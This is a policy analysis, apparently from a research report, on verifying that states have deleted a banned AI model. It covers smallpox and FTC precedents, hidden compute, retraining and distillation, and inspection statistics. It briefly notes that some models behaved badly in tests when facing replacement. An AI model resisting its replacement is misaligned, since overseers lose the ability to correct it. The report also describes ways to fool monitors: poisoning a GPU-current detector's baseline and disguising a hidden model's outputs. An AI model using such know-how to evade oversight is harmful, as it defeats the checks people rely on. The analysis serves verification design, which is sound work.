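In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they held the smallpox virus. WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or send them to another laboratory. By 1984, four years after WHO declared smallpox eradicated, only two authorised collections remained. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta had one, and a Moscow institute had the other, which Russia moved to the Vector laboratory in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams regularly inspect the safety and security of both. Everywhere else, WHO has largely had to rely on what governments and laboratories report.

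On 1 July 2014, US Food and Drug Administration scientists preparing to move a laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found 12 boxes in a cold-storage room. The boxes contained 327 vials of biological samples. Six vials held freeze-dried smallpox virus that apparently dated from the 1950s, and the CDC grew live virus from two of them. The vials had survived the whole campaign to consolidate the world's smallpox stocks, even though they were in a government building in one of the two countries allowed to hold the virus.

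There is no sign that anyone had hidden the vials. The United States had forgotten they existed, so its declaration was honest but wrong. The same could easily happen with a model, for instance if an engineer saved a checkpoint to an old backup system and then changed jobs. A forgotten weights file could also be harder to recognize than the vials, which were labeled, because it can have any name.

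The authorities handled the discovery well. The laboratory reported the vials, government agents escorted them to Atlanta, the CDC informed WHO, and WHO representatives watched their destruction in February 2015. According to the CDC's statement of July 2014, it was already the practice to invite WHO to witness such destruction when old samples turned up. An agreement on AI would need a similar procedure, under which a state could report a forgotten copy and destroy it in front of inspectors without facing the penalties for cheating. Otherwise, officials who found one would have a strong incentive to delete it quietly or keep it. The procedure would need limits, because a state caught with a secret copy would also claim to have forgotten it.

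WHO planned to destroy the two authorised collections, but they still exist. An expert committee recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, then set a deadline of 30 June 1999, postponed it to 2002, and in 2002 let research continue without a fixed date for destruction. Supporters of keeping the virus wanted it for developing vaccines, drugs and tests. They also argued that nobody could rule out secret stocks in other countries, an argument that would also arise over a sealed model.

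Destroying the collections would now achieve less than it would have in 1993. In 2018 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA it had ordered by post for about $100,000.

### When a regulator orders a company to delete a model

Courts and regulators have already ordered the deletion of trained models, though much smaller ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses this remedy against companies that built models with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a company hand over illegal profits.

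Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition software. According to the FTC, it misled people about this and kept the photos of customers who had closed their accounts. The FTC's final order of May 2021 gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users.

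In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the models they had developed with the data. The destruction requirement was worded almost identically to the one in the Everalbum order.

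In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves. The order banned the company from using such systems in its shops for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and required it to instruct third parties that had received them to do the same.

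These definitions would be useful in an AI agreement because they identify a model by its origin instead of its file. A phrase such as "developed in whole or in part using" the prohibited weights would cover retrained descendants and compressed versions. It might also cover an imitation trained on the model's answers, though negotiators should say so explicitly. A broad definition removes the excuse that a slightly altered model is a different one, but it does not make the descendants easier to find.

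The orders are far less useful as a precedent for verifying deletion. Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that they had carried out the deletion. The FTC's orders also generally require later compliance reports and record-keeping, and they let the FTC demand documents and interview employees. None of the three orders provided for a technician to look for remaining copies, and the FTC does not appear to have published any test showing that the models are gone.

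For an American company this may be enough. An executive who lied could go to prison, and in 2021 each violation of such an order could cost a company more than $43,000. A former employee could report a hidden copy to an agency with the power to investigate. None of this works against a government, which would be unlikely to prosecute its own officials for lying on its orders.

The Everalbum case also shows that deleting a model can do little harm to a company that has already replaced it. By the time the FTC announced the case in January 2021, the company had closed the Ever app, was trading as Paravision and said that its newest face-recognition model used no data from Ever's users.

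### The Fable and Mythos order did not ask for the weights

The US government showed in 2026 how quickly it could make a leading model unavailable. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

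The dispute was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, considered the problem grave. Anthropic described it as narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

The order was a licensing requirement. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that Anthropic apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, with criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the measure as a licence requirement on public distribution. The published descriptions of the order mention no duty to delete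 the weights, hand them over or lock them away.

The order probably restricted who could handle the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Customers who query a model never receive its weights, so it is doubtful that answering them counts as a release. Letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights is more clearly a release. Rozenshtein similarly argues that export law fits the weights best, but that a rule covering only the weights would mainly have affected foreign staff, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model. Sending the weights to a data centre abroad would also have needed a licence.

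The government nevertheless targeted the model as a whole. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that if the controlled item was the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model that way. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and then withdrew it.

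The way the restrictions ended shows the difference between controlling access to a model and controlling its weights. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting "significant progress" in talks with the company. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not extend to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For four days, approved organisations could therefore use the model as Mythos 5 while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. An agreement that required deletion would have to name the underlying model, because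 a list of product names could leave out a product that uses it.

On 30 June another letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first order to the last. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could do this because it still had the weights. Sexton complains in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that the government never explained why it had lifted the restrictions or what had changed to make the model safe.

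Compliance with this order was easy to check in one respect, because any of the hundreds of millions of people who had been able to use Fable 5 could see that it had stopped responding. They could not see whether Anthropic was still running it internally, which the order allowed American staff to do. Similarly, if a state announced that it had deleted a model, users could see that the public service had ended but not whether the weights had been deleted.

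### Shelved and retired models

Companies also withhold models voluntarily. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what it did with the weights. It would have ordinary reasons to keep them, such as finding out what went wrong or using them as the starting point for another model.

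OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the name whether the model began from the weights of the shelved GPT-6.1 or from a separate training run. If an agreement had required OpenAI to delete GPT-6.1 and everything derived from it, inspectors would have needed the training records to decide whether GPT-6.2 had to be deleted too.

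A company can retire a model without deleting it. *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* recounts how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back after customers complained, and later retired it from its app for good. OpenAI could restore the model only because it had kept the weights.

In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have interests that deserve some consideration.

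A promise to keep weights is much easier to check than a promise to delete them, because Anthropic could load a retired model in front of an auditor.

Anthropic's promise could also conflict with a deletion order, because it covers models in heavy internal use, and a later agreement could prohibit one of them. The agreement would have to override such promises explicitly and give inspectors access to the archives that companies built to fulfill them. Those archives would contain many large files that nobody had opened for years, and a prohibited checkpoint could go unnoticed among them, as the vials near Washington did.

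## Could a hidden copy be found, or a deleted model rebuilt?

Anyone who wants to use a hidden copy of a model must load it onto chips, so inspectors who cannot find the file might still find the machines that run it, or notice how the state uses the model's output. Even if no copy survives, the state may be able to train the model again, at a cost that falls every year as training methods improve.

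### What it takes to run a kept copy

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would exempt from monitoring cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 TB. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1 TB, so it would fit, with 280 GB left for the text the model is working on.

Such a cluster works in practice. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, publish set-up guides for each model. *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 H800s, which have the same memory as H100s, as the smallest H800 cluster for running that trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for a later version at 4 bits, lists a requirement of about 640 GB, so the exempt cluster could hold two copies.

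The larger Kimi K3 does not fit on 16 H100s. The cloud company Hyperstack tested the model in July and reported in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that the downloaded weights measured 1.56 TB. Split across 16 chips, that is 98 GB each, more than an H100 can hold. Hyperstack instead used 32 H100s, which rented for $64 an hour in total, and the model was ready for use 11 minutes after launch. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips.

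| Model | Memory needed | Cluster that runs it | Within the draft treaty's exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 8 bits | 1 TB plus working space | 16 H800s | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | About 0.64 TB | 8 H200s or 4 B300s | Yes |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1.56 TB plus working space | 32 H100s or 8 B300s | No, but 16 H200s have enough memory and would count as about 16 H100s |

A cluster this small could serve a team, but not a public service with tens of millions of users. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, groups of four B200 chips give each user about 50 tokens a second, and Hyperstack's cluster accepted up to 49 requests at once. If the exempt cluster could serve 50 users at that speed, it would produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 216 million a day. At the 2,000 tokens a second per chip assumed earlier for the traffic gateway, it would produce 32,000 a second. Either rate would keep dozens of software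 agents working day and night, for instance looking for security flaws or helping weapons engineers.

The cluster could not train a comparable model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 500 years. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 accelerators to train. But the 16 chips could adapt a kept model to new tasks, and would take about six months to reach 10²³ operations, the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model.

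### Looking for the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre can be before it becomes too hard to find. They start from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which has identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images.

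A chip's owner is easier to trace than its location. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 chips.

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

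The last row of the table scales their figures down to the draft treaty's exemption.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What inspectors could confuse it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Several hundred known data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
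| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |
| 16 | 16 kW | Perhaps one air-conditioning unit | A small office or workshop |

These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A cluster of 16 chips fits in a room of an existing government building and would be almost impossible to find with satellites or electricity records.

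An agreement could lower the exemption, but it would then have to cover machines as small as a single eight-chip server, which can run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. 20.2 million chips are enough for about 2.5 million such servers. Tracking new chips from the factory would at least stop a hidden stock from growing. It would not cover ordinary servers without AI chips, which can also run large models, though much more slowly, if they have enough memory.

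### Measuring the chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors also need to know that a state is not running the model in its declared data centres, which have plenty of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to check this from outside the chip.

1. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters.
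2. A detection program learned what permitted work looks like from recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating text. It saw no examples of training.
3. Kimpson then ran training on the chip, openly and with five disguises. In one, training took turns with permitted work. In another, the two ran side by side.
4. The program flagged any five-second stretch of current that did not resemble the permitted work, and raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches looked wrong.

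The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, under every disguise tested. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and Kimpson reports that the success rate of one fell to 43 per cent against a disguise that was not among its examples. The new study did not include that disguise.

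The sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would give inspectors about 270,000 false alarms a day. The alarm rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour.

The prover can also sabotage the method by running training while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches that set the alarm level, the monitoring program no longer detected any of the best-hidden training. The program raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would not have noticed the sabotage. They would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the program with training of their own.

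The method has two gaps when used to find a hidden copy. It works only on chips that inspectors can reach, which excludes an undeclared cluster. It also flags work that does not resemble the declared work, but someone who kept a model would mainly use it to answer questions, which may look much like declared work. Kimpson did not test whether the current changes when a chip answers questions with a model other than the declared one.

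### Recognising the model from its answers

Investigators might identify a hidden model from what it writes. Language models differ in the phrases they use most, the mistakes they make and their replies to odd questions. Dario Pasquini and colleagues reported in 2024 that their tool, LLMmap, could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy after as few as eight questions.

That result comes from models the researchers could study beforehand, in applications that answered their questions. In a deletion case, investigators would need a sealed copy of the model or a large sample of its answers from before the deletion. They would also need to be able to query the suspected copy, and a state that uses it for code-breaking or military planning will not let outsiders do that.

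The owner could also disguise a hidden copy by training it further, which changes its habits, or by having a second model rewrite its answers. To counter this, developers can train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase. The verifier could require such a phrase during a monitored training run and try it years later on any suspicious service. The prover would have to let the verifier plant the phrase without learning it, and later training might still remove the unusual reply.

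Even a good match would not prove that the state had kept the weights, because a smaller model trained on the deleted model's answers would share many of its response patterns. False matches would also be common in a wide search. Suppose a test recognises the model 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. If investigators tried it on 1,000 services, one of which used the hidden copy, they should expect about 11 matches, ten of them false.

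A state's behaviour could also point to a hidden copy. If its hackers suddenly began finding software flaws that its declared models could not find, other governments would have reason to suspect one. They could not easily rule out other explanations, such as a better permitted model or access to a foreign one. Very little is known about how often such inferences would be right.

### People who know about the copy

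A hidden copy could be revealed by the people who hide the drive, maintain the machines or use the model. Baker and colleagues list "unclear effectiveness" as a disadvantage of whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well they lie. Intelligence can work without the suspected state's cooperation, but it is harder for third countries to check.

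The more accomplices there are, the more likely exposure becomes, by the same arithmetic as for spot checks of memory. Suppose each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the secret in a given year. A project with 200 people then has a 98 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while a group of ten has an 18 per cent chance. Over five years, the risk for the group of ten rises to 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is an illustration, and the real rate could be lower because a government would choose its most loyal people and threaten them with prison.

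Human sources are better at exposing a secret training project than a stored copy. Two or three technicians can keep a drive in a safe, and a 16-chip cluster needs few more people, but training a new frontier model takes scarce specialists. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to such research, so inspectors could interview many of them regularly. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, although this could be hard to check if the state kept inspectors out of classified research programmes.

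### Training the same model again

A state that has honestly deleted every copy may still have everything it used to make the model. The time it needs to repeat the final training run is

time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful speed per chip).

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, retraining a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 290 days on 10,000. Retraining should be easier than the first attempt because the developers know which settings work and can skip the failed experiments. A state that still had its large data centres could retrain the model in a month if it was willing to break the agreement openly. If it had hidden 10,000 chips, it could rebuild the model secretly within a year.

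Surviving checkpoints shorten the rebuild further. If inspectors destroy the finished model but miss the checkpoint from day 80 of a 90-day run, only a ninth of the training remains, which the 10,000 hidden chips could complete in about 32 days. The prohibited run may also have started from an older model that was legal, as Kimi K3.1 Pro started from K3. Unless the order covers the older model too, the developer only has to repeat the last stage.

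### Smaller models that learned from the deleted one

Distillation preserves some of a model's abilities in a different set of weights by training a second model, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. It learns from the teacher's answers, and sometimes also from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. A state could train a student before the teacher is deleted, or save the teacher's answers and train one later.

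Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. This student model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the computing power used to train the teacher. At the same ratio, training a student of a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 87 days on 1,000 H100s. But the ratio could be very different for a frontier model, because DistilBERT was tiny by current standards and its teacher did much simpler tasks.

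A more modest student would fit within the draft treaty's exemption. Suppose the developer saves 100 billion tokens of the model's best work before the deletion. At 17 bits per token, the text takes up 213 GB. The data centre with 100,000 accelerators described earlier could write it in a little over eight minutes. The developer then takes an existing open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and continues training it on the saved text. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

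6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²² operations.

Sixteen H100s could do this in about a month. The total is also well below the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ for further training. The student would probably be much weaker than its teacher overall, but it might come close in a narrow field such as writing attack code, if most of the saved text covered that field.

Customers can do the same with answers they have already received. If access to the model was ever sold to the public, its answers are on computers all over the world, and some are already in other companies' training data.

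### How long until a smaller run is enough?

Even a state that has given up most of its chips could rebuild the model eventually, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until *C*₁ operations can do what once took *C*₀ is

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln *r*.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall. Their draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, so for a deleted model that took 10²⁶,

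*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

After that, a training run just within the legal limit could recreate the banned model.

More recent estimates are mostly faster, and they disagree widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They measured how much extra computing power raises the score when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Methods added 0.297 points a year, and multiplying the computing power by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points, so the yearly saving was

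exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Their estimate ranges from 1, meaning no saving, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second number, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models.

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold per year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly later models reach a capability that already exists, which is what matters for rebuilding a deleted model. One way of averaging the data gives 60, and the median is 16. The post forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

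In the table, the last column shows when the 16 exempt H100s could retrain the 10²⁶ model in one further year.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
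| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

An agreement that assumed 4.2 years could therefore have less than half that time. The faster rates may overstate how much models have improved, because developers train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress. Part of the progress also comes from training on the output of stronger models, which a state could not do if all such output were gone.

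### Does progress help small training runs?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help small training runs less than large ones, whereas the arithmetic above assumes they help both equally. It estimates that about ten years of improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of roughly 3,360 in the largest runs, but perhaps only 20 in runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Those are yearly improvements of 2.3 times and 1.35 times. At the lower rate, a hundredfold saving takes over 15 years. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows as runs get larger.

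A run of 10²⁴ operations is far closer to the large end of that range, so 2.3 times a year is the more relevant figure, which gives a delay of about 5.7 years. However, the experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI points out that 10²³ is a very long extrapolation from there.

A limit on training could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new methods help only when computing power grows with them, so capability stalls if computing power stops growing. But it also suggests that developers facing a long-term limit might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁴ operations would give every developer a reason to look for such methods.

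The draft treaty would restrict research for this reason. If the restrictions slowed progress from tenfold to threefold a year, the delay would grow from 2.0 to 4.2 years. One discovery could still undo much of that increase. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

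AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether they could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human staff. They did so in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. The simulations leave out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration. A state with a hidden copy of a capable model could use it to research cheaper training methods, though 16 chips would run only a small team of these AI researchers.

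### What else a deletion order would have to cover

An order that named only the finished weights would leave most of these routes open.

| Material | How it helps someone rebuild the model | Can an order remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and older models in the same line | They contain most of the training | Declared copies, if the order names them |
| Students and other models trained on its answers | They already have some of its abilities | Only those that inspectors can identify |
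| Saved answers | They can train a new student | The developer's archive, but not what customers kept |
| Selected training data and practice tasks | They may account for most recent efficiency gains | Declared copies, but not the public sources |
| Code, settings and records of experiments | They spare the developer the failed attempts | Declared copies |
| Large groups of chips | They determine how long retraining takes | Yes, because inspectors can count and remove them |
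| Published research | It makes the next attempt cheaper | No |
| What the staff know | They can rewrite the code and choose the data again | No |

Training data is easy to overlook, but Epoch AI argues that better data, including text written by other models, may explain most of the recent progress. A developer that lost its code but kept its filtered text and practice tasks might recover quickly, because much of the code for training large models is already public.

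The order would also face the problem of hidden copies. Code, settings and notes take up far less space than weights, so they are even easier to hide, and some of the important information fits in an email. Deleting the declared copies would slow down an honest state and deprive investigators of evidence about the original run, so the parties might prefer to seal one set for the investigation before anything is deleted.

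Governments have no acceptable way to remove what the staff know. They can ask where the researchers work and interview them, and a whole team suddenly moving to a military institute would be a warning sign. But the people who trained the model will remember for years which approaches worked, so the time needed to rebuild it depends mostly on how many chips they can get and how much training costs by then.

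## How far should the evidence move a suspicious state?

A government cannot get proof that its rival has deleted every copy of a model, but evidence can still justify less suspicion of a hidden copy. How much less depends on how often a state that had kept a copy would produce the same evidence.

### What one passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio of a test is how much more often an honest state passes it than a cheating one:

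LR = P(pass | no hidden copy) / P(pass | hidden copy).

After a pass, the verifier multiplies the odds that the state is honest by this ratio. Suppose honest states always pass. If *p* is the verifier's suspicion before the test and *c* is the share of cheats who pass, suspicion after a pass is

*pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*).

*vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, uses the same formula to calculate how likely fraud is after a sample of ballots has passed an audit.

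Suppose a verifier sees a 30 per cent chance of a hidden copy. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often states succeed in hiding a model.) A careful cheat would always pass a verified wipe of its declared machines, but some cheats are careless, so suppose 95 per cent pass. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.05, and suspicion falls from 30 per cent to 29. If inspectors had instead monitored the run from before it started, and only 10 per cent of cheats could have hidden a copy from them, the ratio would be 10 and suspicion would fall to about 4 per cent.

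| Share of cheats who pass | Starting from 10% suspicion | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (wipe of declared machines) | 9.5% | 29% | 59% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18% | 43% |
| 10% (full monitoring from before the run) | 1.1% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

After the same inspection, an ally that initially put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent and a rival that put it at 60 per cent could reasonably disagree about whether to lift sanctions.

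Honest states sometimes fail tests too. The United States should have had 102.3 tonnes of plutonium but measured 99.5 tonnes, according to slides by Acton, a nuclear policy researcher. The difference is enough for 350 bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kilograms per weapon. Britain measured 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than it had calculated. Acton concludes that even honest accounting leaves an uncertainty of at least a few per cent of production.

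A data centre's logs will have gaps as well. If only 80 per cent of honest states passed full monitoring, a pass would leave suspicion at 5 per cent instead of 4. A failure would raise it only to 66 per cent, because about a third of the states that failed would be honest.

States also choose when to cheat. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models the inspection of an object that a state has declared to be a nuclear weapon. The model can include an inspector's judgement that the state would use a substitute only if it thought the substitute extremely likely to pass. Likewise, guards might stop nine out of ten attempts to smuggle out a drive containing model weights during exercises, but a government would try only when it expected to succeed. Fewer states would then cheat, but more than a tenth of those that did would succeed.

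### Why five passes may count for little more than one

Suppose a verifier has the prover wipe its servers, destroy its master key, shred its drives, open a random selection of machines and hand over its access logs, and that each of these tests catches half of all cheats. If the tests were independent, a cheat would pass all five about 3 per cent of the time, and passing them would reduce the verifier's estimate of the probability that the prover is cheating from 30 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

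But suppose four in ten cheats took a copy away before inspectors arrived and cleaned up afterwards. They pass every test. For each test to catch half of all cheats, it must catch five in six of the others, so almost none of the others pass all five. Altogether, 40 per cent of cheats pass everything, and suspicion falls only to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

That is 11 times the figure the verifier would get by multiplying. Running more than five tests on the declared machines would not lower it, because those tests cannot detect a copy that left earlier.

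Evidence from human sources can lower the verifier's estimate of the chance that a hidden copy exists. The National Academies consider such sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons, partly because detectors pick up the weapons' radiation only within about 100 metres. Someone who knows about a hidden drive can reveal it even if the gateways were not running when it left. In the earlier illustration, a secret shared by ten people had a 36 per cent chance of lasting five years. If nobody has come forward after five years, the verifier's estimate falls from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. This works only if people could have spoken safely, because where informants expect prison, silence is nearly as likely with a hidden copy as without one.

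*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hidden computing: detection methods work best when one makes up for the weaknesses of another. Heat sensors would probably detect a working underwater data centre only in very shallow or calm water, so the paper recommends adding small underwater microphones and robotic submarines.

### What each side stands to lose

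A test may deter cheating even if it is too weak to reassure the verifier. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studied how to find nuclear weapons hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. Inspectors would check a random tenth of the satellites with equipment that recognises a warhead 90 per cent of the time. If they found nothing, they could be only 43 per cent confident that there were at most five warheads. But a state that had hidden five would have faced a 37 per cent risk of discovery, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it.

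A hidden model is more like a single warhead, which inspectors would have only a 9 per cent chance of finding with the same sample. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would have to check every satellite, which by Huber's calculation takes 69 inspection craft instead of 17. They would at least have a catalogue of the satellites to work from, whereas there is none of the places where someone could keep a drive.

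How much risk is enough depends on the stakes. If a secret copy is worth *V* to a state, exposure would cost it *C*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, keeping the copy does not pay when

*q* > *V* / (*V* + *C*).

A 25 per cent risk of exposure is enough to deter a state that would lose three times as much from exposure as it would gain from the copy, but the risk has to exceed 75 per cent if the gain is three times the loss. Storing a drive in a safe costs almost nothing and carries little risk, so a government could keep one now and decide later whether to use it. The threat of punishment therefore has to last as long as the copy is useful. A credible threat also means that a verifier should start with less suspicion, because fewer states would find cheating worthwhile.

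The verifier can make two mistakes. If it wrongly accepts the claim, it may lift sanctions or give up a model of its own while its rival keeps one. If it wrongly rejects the claim, it punishes a state that complied, as happened to Iraq, and other states learn that deleting a model earns them nothing. Let *A* be the loss from wrongly accepting and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting. The verifier should accept only if its suspicion is below

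*R* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the limit for accepting is a suspicion of 10 per cent, so 4 per cent is low enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent, and even full monitoring in the example leaves too much suspicion. In practice the verifier also has options between accepting and rejecting, such as lifting sanctions in stages.

### Would rivals keep the agreement?

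The flexHEG report by Aarne and Petrie includes a simple model of when two rival blocs would both keep an AI agreement. Each can cooperate or secretly break the rules, and once one detects the other cheating, the agreement collapses into an unrestricted race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C), the value of an agreement that both sides keep, which is set at 1;
- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe;
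- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through loss of control over AI or a destructive war;
- P(W | D), the chance that the side that cheats first wins.

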